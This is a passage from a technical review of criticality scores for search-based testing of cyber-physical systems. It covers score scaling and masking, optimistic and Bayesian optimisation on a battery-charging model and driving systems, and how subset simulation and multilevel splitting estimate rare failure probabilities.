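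If the car reaches a top speed of 5 in the first 10 time units and its engine never turns faster than 1,000, the speed part has a robustness of 50 − 5 = 45 and the engine part has a robustness of 1,000 − 2,700 = −1,700. An "or" takes the larger value, so the run has a robustness of 45.

Peltomäki and Porres scale this number by dividing it by the largest value possible for the part that determined the result, which they derive from that part's *effective range*. For the speed part, the range is −70 to 50, so the scaled robustness is 45/50 = 0.9. All violations get the value 0. Dividing instead by the largest robustness that either part can have, 4,800 − 2,700 = 2,100, would give 45/2,100, or about 0.02. The run would then look close to a violation, although the car was barely moving.

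The method makes each value easier to interpret, but it does not remove masking, because it scales the robustness only after comparing the margins in raw units. Suppose the requirement were instead "speed below 50 and engine speed below 2,700". A run with a top speed of 10 and a top engine speed of 2,659 has margins of 40 and 41. The speed margin is smaller, so the scaled robustness is 40/50 = 0.8. If the top engine speed rises by two revolutions per minute to 2,661, its margin becomes 39 and determines the result. The scaled robustness falls to 39/2,700, or 0.014, so a run that appeared safe now appears close to failing.

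Component scores avoid this jump because the user scales each quantity before taking the maximum. With a floor value of 0 and c = 0.8, the engine speed would score about 0.79 in both runs and the car's speed 0.16, so κ would hardly change.

Users can also build the scaling into a formula by hand. Peltomäki and Porres (2022), in *Falsification of Multiple Requirements for Cyber-Physical Systems Using Online Generative Adversarial Networks*, did so for a requirement on the same kind of gearbox model. If the engine stays below 3,000 revolutions per minute for 30 time units, the car's speed must stay below 35 for the first 4. Their function is

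½ · (35 − highest speed)/35 if the engine stays below 3,000

(highest engine speed)/3,000 − ½ otherwise

In the first case the value is at most 0.5, and in the second it is at least 0.5. The search therefore has to bring the engine speed down before the car's speed affects the result. With this function and two similar requirements, the search found a violation in all 50 repetitions, after an average of 22.8 runs, of which 20 were random. This success is weak evidence about the scaling, however, because almost constant inputs easily violate these requirements and the test generator tends to start with such inputs.

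### What it means to compare hours with degrees

Chalupa and colleagues point out that when a formula mixes physical units, the maximum compares incompatible quantities and the result has no direct physical meaning. They suggest first dividing each quantity by known operating bounds. This removes the units, but the comparison still depends on which bounds the user chooses.

In the recalibrated battery function, a delay of 27 minutes and a temperature excess of 3.5 °C both score 0.85, although no requirement defines them as equally critical. If the user switches to the two-piece temperature score with a fatal temperature of 60 °C, the same excess scores 0.88 and ranks above the delay.

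Both versions give every run the same verdict because each scores the two limits at exactly 0.8. The requirements determine how hours compare with degrees only at those limits. Away from them, κ can reliably rank two overheated batteries, but its ranking of an overheated battery against a late one depends on the floor and fatal values. The choice of these values matters more in a weighted sum, where changing a fatal value can also move runs across the threshold.

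Component scores built with the calibration rule do not depend on the unit of measurement. This avoids the problem that made Breach fail, but masking still occurs.

### Keeping the requirements separate

Testers can also keep the component scores separate. Each requirement keeps its own threshold, and a run fails if any score reaches its threshold, so testers don't have to choose weights or a common scale. Steering a search with several scores at once remains difficult.

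*Multi-objective search* compares runs by *dominance*, which *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* defines for fitness values that the search minimises. For criticality scores, where higher means more critical, the definition is reversed, so one run dominates another if it scores at least as high on every requirement and higher on at least one. A run with scores of 0.5 and 0.7 dominates one with 0.4 and 0.6. If the first run is instead compared with one that scores 0.9 and 0.3, neither dominates the other, so the search keeps both. The runs that no other run dominates form the *Pareto set*. Researchers call search with a large number of requirements *many-objective search*.

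Dominance becomes less useful as the number of requirements grows. If the scores were independent, the chance that one of two random runs dominates the other would be 2/2ⁿ for n requirements. That is 50% for two requirements, 6% for five and about one in 262,000 for 19. With so many requirements, almost every run belongs to the Pareto set, and the search has little basis for ranking them.

A priority order avoids this without introducing weights. *ScenicRules* (2026), a benchmark for automated driving, arranges 19 objectives by priority in a hierarchical rulebook and gives each its own violation score. If avoiding a collision ranks above staying near the lane centre, nobody has to decide how many metres of deviation equal one collision. But a strict order lets a trivial breach of a high-ranking rule outweigh a severe breach of a lower one.

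Another option is to learn how each requirement behaves. In the same 2022 paper, Peltomäki and Porres tested this on an artificial problem that requires three functions of three variables to stay above zero. Two never fall below 5 and only the third can become negative, so the problem resembles the gearbox, whose engine limit cannot be violated. One neural network learned to predict the robustness of a test, and a second learned to propose tests with low predicted robustness. Each attempt was limited to 80 evaluations.

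| What the search used | Successful attempts out of 50 |
|---|---|
| Only the smallest of the three values | 16 |
| A separate pair of networks for each requirement | 39 |
| Separate pairs, with one chosen at each step | 46 |

Separate models need no extra simulations, since one run supplies the measurements for every requirement. They do need more training, because n requirements mean training n pairs of networks at every step. The last method in the table reduces this by training only one pair at a time after a warm-up period, favouring requirements that have often produced the lowest robustness. It performed better than training all the pairs, but the difference is only just statistically significant and the evidence comes from a single artificial problem.

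Deterministic Optimistic Optimization and other methods that expect a single κ can't use a separate score for each requirement. Testers could run such a method once per requirement, but each search would get only part of the simulation budget. To calculate the probability that a run breaks at least one of two requirements, testers must also add the two individual probabilities and subtract the probability that the run breaks both, which the separate searches do not provide.

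Wu and colleagues compared a combined score with separate scores in tests of a neural-network driving system on six simulated roads. Both methods use reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error how to change the traffic around the car so that the car breaks several requirements. One method averages the rewards for the requirements with equal weights, and the other, Envelope Q-learning, keeps them separate.

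Separate rewards and the equal-weight average were about equally effective in many cases. Separate rewards tended to produce more violations and consistently produced a wider variety of scenarios, while the average tended to produce more severe violations. The results also depended on which requirements were combined and, to a lesser degree, on the road. Wu and colleagues recommend separate rewards when variety and coverage matter most, and note that the average may be better at exposing severe violations.

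The experiment mainly compares varying weights with fixed ones, because Envelope Q-learning draws a new set of weights for each episode and chooses its actions by the weighted sum. Neither method uses the maximum, so the results do not show how a function like the battery's κ would have performed. The aim was also different, because Wu and colleagues wanted several violations in the same scenario. For independent requirements, they point to MORLOT, an earlier method that combines reinforcement learning with many-objective search to build a set of tests that together violate as many requirements as possible.

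## How bounds, plateaus and slopes steer the search

A search algorithm chooses the next point in the test space using only the scores of earlier runs. Those scores help only if nearby points tend to have similar scores. If κ changed at random from one point to the next, no method could do better than random sampling, however well the user had calibrated the threshold.

### What a smoothness condition says

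The usual way to state that nearby points score alike is the Lipschitz condition:

|κ(x) − κ(y)| ≤ L · d(x, y)

Here d(x, y) is the distance between two points, and the constant L limits how steeply κ can change. If L is 2 and a run scores 0.5, every point closer than 0.15 must score below 0.8, so a single simulation clears a disc of the test space. The distance depends on how the user scales the parameters. Grujic and colleagues rescaled the battery's test space to a unit square, so a difference of 4.5 °C in ambient temperature counts as much as a difference of 9 amperes.

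Optimisation algorithms can manage with less. Valko, Carpentier and Munos (2013), in *Stochastic Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization*, require only that the function does not fall too fast around one of its highest points, x*:

κ(x*) − κ(x) ≤ ℓ(x, x*)

ℓ can be any measure of dissimilarity that is symmetric and is zero only for identical points. For a bounded score, most of this condition holds automatically. If κ lies between 0 and 1, the left side never exceeds 1, so the condition can fail only where ℓ is below 1, which means close to x*.

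Grujic and colleagues also used the bound to choose a search setting in the battery study. They set the allowance for higher scores elsewhere in a cell to νρʰ, where h, the depth, is the number of halvings that produced the cell. They chose ν = 1 because two scores between 0 and 1 cannot differ by more than 1; an unbounded score offers no such starting value. Since no run scored below 0.36, ν = 0.64 would have been enough.

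The bound does not determine ρ, which sets how fast the allowance shrinks. Under the Lipschitz condition, a natural choice is ρ = √0.5, or about 0.71, because halving a square cell twice halves its side length, and the allowance should halve too. Grujic and colleagues did not know how smooth their function was, so they tried ten values of ρ between 0.1 and 0.99.

### A smooth battery with a switching controller

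Grujic and colleagues argue that their function is Lipschitz continuous. They reason that if it fell too fast around a maximum, a small change in current or ambient temperature would cause a large change in charging time or battery temperature, and they assume that the system is not that sensitive. They add that sampling would be a poor way to find such sharp peaks, but this does not show that the function has none.

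The equations for charge and temperature are smooth, but the controller that sets the current is not. It pauses charging when the battery reaches a temperature limit and resumes only once the battery has cooled by a certain amount, a gap known as hysteresis. Suppose that one battery peaks a hundredth of a degree below the limit and finishes in 7 hours. Another, in very slightly warmer air, reaches the limit, pauses for half an hour and finishes in 7.5 hours. The time score jumps from 0.78 to 0.83, crossing the threshold of 0.8. These numbers are invented, but any pause with a minimum length produces such a jump. Without the gap, the slope of the score changes at the switching point but the score doesn't jump, because a battery that barely reaches that point spends almost no time in the slower mode.

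The search can still work, because the weaker condition concerns only the area around one maximum. If the hottest corner of the test space contains a patch of runs that all score 1, x* can be in the middle of the patch, and a steep enough ℓ allows for any jump outside it. The jumps matter more to a user who wants to know where the critical region ends, because scores on the compliant side of a jump don't show that the edge is near.

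### Optimistic optimisation, step by step

Munos (2011), in *Optimistic Optimization of a Deterministic Function without the Knowledge of its Smoothness*, introduced two of the algorithms that Grujic and colleagues tried. Deterministic Optimistic Optimization (DOO) proceeds as follows on the battery's test space:

1. Simulate the centre of the whole space, which is 17.5 °C and 55 amperes.
2. Cut the space in half across its longest side and simulate the centre of each half.
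3. For every cell that is still in one piece, add the allowance νρʰ to the score at its centre. The total is an optimistic guess at the highest score in the cell.
4. Cut the cell with the highest total in half, simulate both new centres, and return to step 3 until the simulation budget runs out.

With ν = 1, ρ = 0.5 and invented scores, the situation after three cuts might look like this:

| Cell | Depth | Score at centre | Allowance | Total |
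|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 17.5 °C, any current | 1 | 0.40 | 0.500 | 0.900 |
| Above 17.5 °C, below 55 A | 2 | 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.750 |
| 17.5 to 28.75 °C, above 55 A | 3 | 0.65 | 0.125 | 0.775 |
| Above 28.75 °C, above 55 A | 3 | 0.82 | 0.125 | 0.945 |

DOO splits the last cell next. The cold half ranks a close second, even though its centre has the lowest score, because it is large and a single run gives little information about it.

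Simultaneous Optimistic Optimization (SOO) needs neither ν nor ρ. In each round it goes through the depths from the largest cells to the smallest. At each depth it cuts the cell with the highest score if that score beats those of all larger cells already cut in the round. SOO therefore keeps cutting large cells even when smaller ones score higher. Because it compares scores without adding anything to them, any rescaling that preserves their order leaves its choices unchanged. *Derivative-Free & Order-Robust Optimisation* (2019) lists SequOOL as a later improvement on SOO.

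Hierarchical Optimistic Optimization (HOO) allows for noisy scores. It simulates a random point in the chosen cell, then takes the average score of all runs inside the cell and adds νρʰ and a term for chance, √(2 ln N / T), where N is the number of runs so far and T the number inside the cell. Parallel Optimistic Optimization (POO) runs several copies of HOO with different values of ρ and shares the simulation results among them. *Black-box optimization of noisy functions with unknown smoothness* (Grill et al., 2015) proved that not knowing the smoothness worsens POO's performance by at most a factor that grows very slowly with the number of runs.

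### What 4,000 runs found

Grujic and colleagues gave every algorithm 4,000 simulations and counted the runs that scored 0.8 or more.

| Algorithm | Settings tried | Critical runs | Share of the budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo | five repeats | 24 to 32, on average 29.4 | 0.7% |
| HOO | ten values of ρ | 422 to 2,132 | 11% to 53% |
| POO | ten values of ρ | 787 to 2,023 | 20% to 51% |
| SOO | four depth limits | 3,163 to 3,177 | 79% |
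| DOO | ten values of ρ | 3,641 to 3,985 | 91% to 99.6% |

Even with its worst setting, HOO found 14 times as many critical runs as random sampling, and DOO found at least 120 times as many. The critical runs counted here all lay in the corner of the test space with high ambient temperature and high available current.

HOO lagged behind because it is designed for noise that the battery model does not have. Near the end of the search, with N at 4,000, the chance term is about 4 for a cell with one run and 0.4 for a cell with a hundred. It stays above 0.64, the full range of the battery's scores, until a cell has had about 40 runs. Grujic and colleagues note that a fair comparison would require removing this term. They also suggest that it explains why the HOO settings performed about equally well for the first 1,300 runs.

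As the setting ρ increased, HOO's count fell from 2,064 at ρ = 0.1 to 422 at 0.8, then rose to 2,132 at 0.99. Repeats with new random seeds varied by only about 1%, so chance does not explain the pattern. It probably results from how ρ affects the allowance. The allowance is negligible after a few cuts when ρ is close to 0 and nearly the same for every cell when ρ is close to 1, so in both cases the scores alone determine which cell comes next. At intermediate values, large cells get a substantially larger allowance than small ones, and the algorithm uses more runs to explore. DOO shows a weaker version of the same pattern, with its lowest count at ρ = 0.9.

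The value that suits a Lipschitz function, about 0.71, therefore lies in the range where HOO found the fewest critical runs. The theory concerns how close the algorithm gets to the highest score, whereas the study counted runs above 0.8, so the two results don't contradict each other. An algorithm can reach a high count by finding one critical spot and staying there. *Bayesian Multi-Scale Optimistic Optimization* (2014) states that DOO's performance depends crucially on knowing the true local smoothness. The battery results seem to clash with this because the study counted critical runs, and because almost any setting leads to the right place on a function that simply rises towards one corner. Grujic and colleagues recommend starting with SOO or POO on other systems.

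### Why the highest count gave the poorest map

At DOO's best setting, only 15 of its 4,000 runs fell outside the critical region. DOO concentrated the rest in the upper corner, where scores are close to 1, and hardly sampled the transition zone, where scores climb from 0.8 to 1. Grujic and colleagues learned almost nothing from it about the size of the critical region. HOO, POO and SOO found fewer critical runs but outlined the region well enough.

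The cap at 1 makes this behaviour worse. Suppose a patch of the corner scores exactly 1. Every cell in the patch then has a total above 1, however small it gets, and cutting it produces two more such cells. DOO can choose a cell in the transition zone with a score of 0.85 only while the cell's allowance exceeds 0.15. With ρ = 0.5, the allowance falls below that at depth 3, when the cell still covers an eighth of the test space, and DOO never returns to it.

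A patch of this kind can use up any budget. If it covers 0.5% of the test space, it contains about 20 of the 4,096 cells at depth 12 and about 2,600 of the 524,288 cells at depth 19. Valko and colleagues measure this growth with the *near-optimality dimension*, which describes how fast the number of cells with near-maximum scores grows as the cells shrink. A pointed peak has dimension 0, because the number of such cells stays roughly constant. A flat top in a two-dimensional test space has dimension 2, the worst case, because every cell on it always remains a candidate.

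Within such a patch, κ also cannot guide the search from a charge that just misses the nine-hour cut-off towards one that would never end.

### Flat ground lower down

The random runs show two more plateaus. When the air is cool and the available current is low, κ stays at about 0.36, the score of the starting temperature, so it gives the search no direction to follow.

The unused range below 0.36 also hampers the search, at least for algorithms that add an allowance to the scores. If the user stretched the scores to fill the range from 0 to 1, HOO's chance term would fall below their spread after about 17 runs in a cell instead of 40. Raising the temperature's floor value to 20 °C, with a recalibrated fatal value of 58.75 °C, would give the flat patch a slope, because the temperature score there would drop to 0 and the charging time would determine κ. But this slope would not help the search,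 because it would point towards lower currents and longer charging times, away from the hot corner where the violations are.

The other plateau lies next to the critical corner. Here the controller keeps reducing the current to stop the battery from heating up, so the peak temperature hardly changes from run to run. Fast charging ends at 40 °C, which corresponds to a score of 0.65. The system itself causes this plateau, so changing the floor or the fatal value won't remove it. When a protection function is well designed, the score doesn't show how much it is intervening until it fails. To restore a slope, the user would have to measure something that still varies, such as the share of the run spent in slow charging or paused.

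### Three ways to reshape the score

A user can redirect a search by changing the shape of κ around and above the threshold. The following runs all use c = 0.8 and differ only in charging time.

| Charging time | κ with the cap at 1 | Flat above c: min{κ, c} | Closeness to c: 1 − \|κ − c\| | No cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.4 h | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| 7.02 h | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.78 |
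| 7.38 h | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.98 | 0.82 |
| 11.7 h | 1.00 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 1.30 |

**Flattening above c** gives all violations the same score, so the search no longer prioritises severe violations over slight ones. A search that only climbs will stop at the first violation it finds. DOO instead spreads its runs evenly over the critical region, because it breaks ties in favour of larger cells. Flattening also makes DOO search the surroundings of that region more closely. With ρ = 0.5, DOO stops exploring a compliant cell with a score of 0.75 at depth 2 if other cells score 1, but only at depth 5 if no cell scores more than 0.8.

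**Rewarding closeness to c** moves the highest scores to the edge of the critical region, so the search samples both sides of it. In two dimensions the edge is a line, and the number of cells along a line doubles with every two cuts, while the number in a patch doubles with every cut. The same budget therefore traces the edge in much finer detail. The reshaped score cannot serve as a verdict, because a comfortable pass and a severe violation both get 0.80, so the user has to keep the original κ or a separate oracle for that. If κ jumps across the threshold, as it might when a pause sets in, there may also be no run whose κ is close to c.

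**Removing the cap** steers the search toward ever worse violations. The battery simulation would have to run well past nine hours, and a charge that never ends would need an arbitrary score. The user would also lose the bound that supplied ν.

The score that Javanmardi and colleagues use has such a tail, because it keeps rising with impact speed once two vehicles collide. They searched with a genetic algorithm that repeatedly recombined a population of 500 scenarios. After about 50 generations, the population's average score was almost as high as its best, and both were in the range that only collisions reach. Near misses had largely disappeared from the population.

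To stop the scenarios from all becoming alike, Javanmardi and colleagues sorted them into groups and kept the best of each. Grouping by input parameters, such as speeds and arrival times, gave six scenarios at a junction in one run, but only two types of collision. Grouping by the angle between the cars and the point of impact gave four scenarios, each with a different type of collision. A steep score guides the search toward severe failures, but another part of the algorithm has to provide the variety.

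### Searching for the edge itself

Some testers aim to find the boundary from the start. The survey by Zhong and colleagues lists "critical boundaries" as a separate objective from finding severe failures or many failures. Its example is a 2018 study of adaptive cruise control.

When only one parameter varies, testers can find the failure boundary without a graded score. *Beyond Infraction Scores* (2026) describes a test in which a simulated car has to drive through a gap between obstacles. The researchers narrowed the gap step by step and ran each driving agent several times at each width. One agent, TFv6, had a clear minimum width below which it did not enter the gap. The researchers call the resulting curve a failure-boundary profile. It shows how much room the agent needs, which a list of its worst crashes would not reveal. The method works only if the tester already knows which parameter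 to vary, and testing every combination of several parameters soon takes too many simulation runs.

*ScenePilot* (Ruan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) targets a different boundary, the band of scenarios that are physically solvable but still make the system fail. Methods that simply maximise danger tend to produce crashes that no driver could have avoided. In tests with several driving systems, ScenePilot raised the collision rate by 6.2 percentage points while keeping the scenarios physically valid. Training the systems on these scenarios then reduced their crash rates.

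### Bayesian optimisation and a misleading score

Bayesian optimisation estimates the smoothness of κ from the runs, so the user doesn't have to specify it. It fits a statistical model, usually a Gaussian process, that predicts a score for every untested point, with an uncertainty for each prediction. The model assumes that κ varies smoothly, and fitting it to the data estimates how quickly κ changes with each parameter. A rule then picks the next point by balancing high predictions against high uncertainty.

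*Bayesian Optimization applied for accelerated Virtual Validation of the Autonomous Driving Function* (Awasthi, Imran and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to a motion planner, the software that plans a car's path. The car approaches a slower vehicle on a two-lane road, and the tests vary the two vehicles' speeds and the initial gap between them. The planner can fail by swerving off the road, or because its solver finds no valid path at the start, in which case the car never moves.

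The researchers compared two scores: the car's largest sideways distance from the road's centre line, with a limit of 3.5 metres, and the solver's status, which is either "solved" or "failed". They also compared two rules for picking the next point. Thompson sampling draws one plausible function from the model at random and tests the point where that function is highest. Probability of improvement picks the point most likely to beat the best score so far, which makes it greedy.

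| Score | Rule | Repeats that missed a failure type within 150 runs |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways distance | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |
| Solver status | Thompson sampling | 0 of 10 |
| Sideways distance | Probability of improvement | 5 of 10 |
| Solver status | Probability of improvement | 2 of 10 |

The greedy rule did worst with the graded score because that score makes a complete planner failure look like an uneventful drive. When the solver fails at the outset, the car stays at its starting position, 1.75 metres from the centre line, and so scores only half the limit. The sideways distance therefore leads the search towards swerving cars but not towards solver failures. With the solver status, the score is flat until the search hits a failure, so the algorithm keeps moving to wherever its uncertainty is greatest, which is inefficient but covers the test space.

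Adding wind, road grip and the car's position in its lane made the problem clearer. With Thompson sampling and the sideways distance, one repeat needed 472 runs to find a solver failure. Alternating between the two scores at each step made the search for these failures faster and more consistent. A user could also repair the score by giving failed solves a high value, as Grujic and colleagues did with unfinished charges, but this would create a cliff that a model that assumes smoothness represents poorly.

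Awasthi and colleagues report that their method needs one to two orders of magnitude fewer runs than a complete grid, which took 1,331 simulations with three parameters. The grid is a weak baseline because each type of failure made up about 4% of it, so random draws from it would find both types after about 37 runs on average. The paper reports averages of under 100 runs for the Bayesian search, so it doesn't establish an advantage over random testing. Its comparison between the scores is more informative.

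### Hand-written and generated scores

Where a requirement gives little slope, engineers can add some from their own knowledge of the system. Formica, Fan and Menghi (2022), in *Search-based Software Testing Driven by Automatically Generated and Manually Defined Fitness Functions*, tested this idea. A tool computes an automatic fitness value, the robustness, from a requirement in temporal logic. An engineer writes a manual one. For the requirement that a car's speed stay below 120 miles per hour, a manual function might be the average braking minus the average throttle, since hard acceleration without braking is likely to break the limit. The search minimises

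f = p · f_auto + (1 − p) · f_manual

where p is between 0 and 1. The manual part may depend only on the inputs, so it says nothing about whether the system violated the requirement. The search therefore stops only when the automatic part falls below zero.

The researchers tried seven values of p on 39 combinations of requirements and input ranges, with 50 repeats each and at most 300 simulations per repeat.

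| Score | Repeats that found a failure, out of 1,950 |
|---|---|
| Manual only | 1,118 (57%) |
| Automatic only | 1,121 (57%) |
| Equal weights | 1,275 (65%) |
| Best p for each combination | 1,354 (69%) |

The automatic and manual scores did equally well overall, but each did better on different requirements. For a requirement that fourth gear, once engaged, stay engaged for 2.5 seconds, the automatic score found a failure in 4% of the repeats and the manual one in 62%. A gear is either engaged or not, so the robustness probably has little slope to guide the search. For one of the requirements that link engine speed to car speed, the automatic score found a failure in every repeat and the manual one in 40%. The last row of the table is too favourable because Formica and colleagues chose each p after seeing the results, a choice that equal weights do not require.

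Two students with only a short description of each model took about six minutes to write each manual function. For five of six requirements, at least one of them wrote a function that led the search to a failure. The trial was small, and a manual function can also steer the search away from failures its writer did not expect.

Mixing the two values works only if they have comparable scales. Formica and colleagues divide throttle and brake by their permitted ranges, so the manual value lies between −1 and 1, and they keep the automatic value in the same range. Without this scaling, a speed margin in miles per hour would outweigh the manual value even with equal weights.

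The curve that turns a distance into a bounded score also determines where the score is steep and where it is flat. The score 1/(1 + time-to-collision) rises from 0.33 to 0.50 as the time-to-collision falls from 2 seconds to 1, but only from 0.083 to 0.091 as it falls from 11 seconds to 10, so a search that starts among safe runs gets a very weak signal. A linear score with a floor value of 5 seconds has the same slope everywhere below 5 seconds and is flat above it. SOO would treat the curved score the same as the raw time-to-collision, because both put the runs in the same order, but it would have nothing to guide it on the flat part of the linear score. DOO, HOO and Bayesian optimisation use the size of the differences between scores, so the choice of curve also changes which runs they try next.

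## What the numerical value says about closeness to failure

A charging run with a criticality score of 0.79 is just below the battery's threshold of 0.8. Under the published formulas, that score means either that the battery peaked 1.7 °C below its temperature limit or that it finished charging about five minutes before the deadline. The score does not imply that slightly warmer weather would have caused a failure, or that such a charge will probably fail one day.

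### Three kinds of closeness

A run can be close to failure in three senses:

- *Small margin.* A measured quantity is near its limit. Component scores express this kind of closeness.
- *Small change of parameters.* A slightly different ambient temperature or current would lead to a violation.
- *High probability.* Conditions in real use vary enough, and often enough, to make a violation likely.

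Testers can measure the margin from a single run. They have to simulate nearby points to find the smallest harmful change, and they also need to know how conditions vary to estimate the probability of failure. Three hypothetical charges show how much these measures can differ. In each example, only the ambient temperature varies, following a normal distribution around its value in the run.

| Run | Score | Margin | Rise in ambient temperature that causes a violation | Standard deviation of ambient temperature | Chance of a violation |
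|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| J | 0.79 | 1.7 °C | 6 °C | 3 °C | 2.3% |
| K | 0.72 | 43 minutes | 1 °C | 0.3 °C | 0.04% |
| M | 0.75 | 4.4 °C | 4 °C | 4 °C | 16% |

Run J has the smallest margin, but the controller is keeping the battery temperature down and can handle another 6 °C. In run K, a rise of one degree would trigger an hour's pause and make the charge late, but the car is in an air-conditioned garage, where such a rise almost never happens. Run M is by far the most likely to fail because it takes place outdoors in a changeable climate, although neither its margin nor the temperature rise it can tolerate stands out.

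Structural engineers use the reliability index β to link the second sense to the third. They convert all uncertain inputs into independent standard normal variables, so that typical conditions lie near the origin, and β is the distance from the origin to the nearest failing point. If the edge of the failure region is a straight line, the failure probability is Φ(−β), the chance that a standard normal variable falls below −β. This is about 3.2 in 100,000 for β = 4 and 2.9 in 10 million for β = 5. A curved edge or a second failing point at the same distance changes the probability. *The Geometry of Limit State Function Graphs and Subset Simulation* (Breitung, 2017) gives an example with both, where the probability approaches √2 times Φ(−β) as β grows.

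The index β depends only on where the failures lie so, unlike the value of a criticality score, it does not change when engineers rewrite the score but keep the same failures. Breitung names this invariance as an important reason for the index's adoption.

### What the threshold leaves open

A well-calibrated threshold does not give the other scores a meaning. The argument takes four steps:

1. The coincidence condition asks only whether κ(x) is at or above c. It makes no demand on how far above or below.
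2. Take any strictly increasing function h that maps the range from 0 to 1 into itself and leaves c where it is. The new score h(κ(x)) then reaches c in exactly the same runs as κ(x), so it meets the condition too.
3. There are infinitely many such functions h. The resulting scores all put the runs in the same order, but they disagree about the differences and ratios between them.
4. The requirements state limits and nothing else, so they give no reason to prefer one of these scores to another.

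The table applies two such functions to the scores below c = 0.8 and leaves higher scores unchanged.

| κ | κ²/0.8 | 0.7 + κ/8 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.750 |
| 0.60 | 0.45 | 0.775 |
| 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.799 |
| 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.900 |

The run in the first row is halfway to the threshold, a quarter of the way, or almost at it, depending on the column. The verdicts are the same in all three columns. A statement such as "this run was twice as critical as that one" therefore reflects the choice of formula rather than a property of the battery.

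The coincidence condition does not determine even the order of scores among compliant runs, since a function that gave each of them an arbitrary number below 0.8 would also satisfy it. The order comes from a separate condition that a worse measurement must never lower the score. With two requirements, that condition leaves many pairs of runs unranked.

Users can also justify the magnitudes, but they need more evidence. Data on cell damage could show that each step on the temperature scale adds equal harm. Or testers could take many runs that score about 0.79, repeat them under realistic variation and count the failures. If 12% failed, a score of 0.79 would mean a 12% risk of failure for that system under that pattern of variation.

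### Estimating a probability level by level

Plain Monte Carlo simulation avoids the problem because it depends only on whether each run is critical. Randomly sampling the battery would give the same count of critical runs with any of the three scores in the table.

*Subset simulation*, which Siu-Kui Au and James Beck published in 2001, needs far fewer runs but also uses the scores below the threshold. It breaks a rare event F into a chain of nested events F₁, F₂, …, Fₘ, each harder to reach than the one before, with F itself at the end:

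P(F) = P(F₁) · P(F₂ | F₁) · … · P(Fₘ | Fₘ₋₁)

Here P(F₂ | F₁) is the probability of F₂ among runs that have already reached F₁. *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) explains the idea with coin flips. Ten heads in ten flips has a probability of 1 in 1,024, which takes many attempts to measure directly. But this probability is the product of ten factors of one half, and each factor is easy to measure.

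With a criticality function, the method works as follows:

1. Draw 1,000 points according to how often they occur in real use, simulate them and rank them by score.
2. Keep the 100 highest. The lowest score among them becomes the first level, and the first factor is 0.1.
3. Take small random steps from the points just kept until there are 1,000 again. The acceptance rule favours conditions that are common in real use and rejects any step that falls below the level.
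4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 with ever higher levels until at least 100 of the 1,000 runs score c or more. The share of these runs is the last factor.

Suppose the search passes four levels and 320 of the last 1,000 runs are critical. The estimated failure probability is then 0.1⁴ × 0.32, or 3.2 in 100,000, after about 4,600 simulations. The same number of purely random runs would most likely contain no failure.

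The levels come from a ranking, so rescaling the scores doesn't change the selection if their order stays the same. Åsljung (2022), in *On Statistical Methods for Safety Validation of Automated Vehicles*, makes this point about driving scenarios and adds that scores must be comparable between types of scenario. Otherwise the search favours some types and explores the others too little.

*Multilevel splitting* uses the same product for simulators with random noise, where one starting point can lead to many outcomes. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, applied it to a simulated car that changes lanes on a motorway while its sensors make random errors. They scored each run by its temporal-logic robustness. They started with 250 runs and discarded the 25 safest at each stage. They replaced these by copying surviving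 runs up to the moment each first passed the current level, then simulating the remainder of each copy with new random errors. Each stage contributes a factor of 225/250, or 0.9, to the product.

| Traffic rule | Share of violations in 100,000 random runs | Estimate from splitting | Estimate from 250 random runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance | 0.91% | 0.88% | 1.2% |
| No unnecessary braking | 0.20% | 0.15% | 0 |
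| Do not obstruct traffic | 0.36% | 0.47% | 0 |
| Do not overtake on the right | 0.0048% | 0.035% | 0 |

Averaged over five repeats, the splitting estimates were close to the reference values for three rules but about seven times too high for the rarest. The reference value for that rule is itself rough, since it rests on about five violations. The comparison with 250 random runs also favors splitting, because splitting needs more simulation than that. If each stage multiplies the probability by 0.9, reaching 0.2% takes about 59 stages and some 1,500 partial re-runs on top of the original 250.

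Plateaus in the score can stop the method. If all surviving runs have the same robustness, the method cannot separate the safest runs, which it would discard, from the runs it would copy. For the rule with the rarest violations, this happened unacceptably often when Innes and Ramamoorthy discarded very few or very many runs per stage.

### A failure region that the levels miss

A score can have the right threshold and still lead subset simulation to the wrong failures. Breitung constructed a small example with two standard normal inputs, u₁ and u₂. The score g is a limit-state function, with failure below zero, and is the smaller of two parts:

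g₁ = 0.85 − 0.1·u₁ up to u₁ = 3.5, and 4 − u₁ beyond

g₂ = 2.3 − u₂ up to u₂ = 2, and 0.5 − 0.1·u₂ beyond

The system therefore fails if u₁ exceeds 4, which has a probability of about 3 in 100,000, or if u₂ exceeds 5, which has a probability of about 3 in 10 million. Almost all failures belong to the u₁ branch. But g₁ falls slowly at first and steeply only near the end, while g₂ does the opposite. The normal distribution gives the exact composition of each level:

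| Event | Total probability | Part from u₁ | Part from u₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 10% | u₁ > 1.65 (5.0%) | u₂ > 1.62 (5.3%) |
| Level 2 | 1% | u₁ > 3.73 (0.009%) | u₂ > 2.33 (0.99%) |
| Level 3 | 0.1% | u₁ > 3.81 (0.007%) | u₂ > 3.11 (0.09%) |
| Failure | 0.0032% | u₁ > 4 (0.0032%) | u₂ > 5 (0.00003%) |

Both branches contribute about equally to level 1. To reach level 2, a point in the u₂ branch has to move only from 1.62 to 2.33, whereas one in the u₁ branch has to move from 1.65 to 3.73. Breitung used 500 samples per level. At level 1, an average of only 0.5 of them lie beyond u₁ = 3.73, so most runs have none. The u₁ branch then disappears from the sample, and small steps within the u₂ branch are very unlikely to lead back to it.

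The search continues to u₂ = 5 and produces an estimate of about 2.9 in 10 million, roughly 110 times too low. Nothing in the output looks wrong, because the last batch contains plenty of runs and those counted as failures are real failures.

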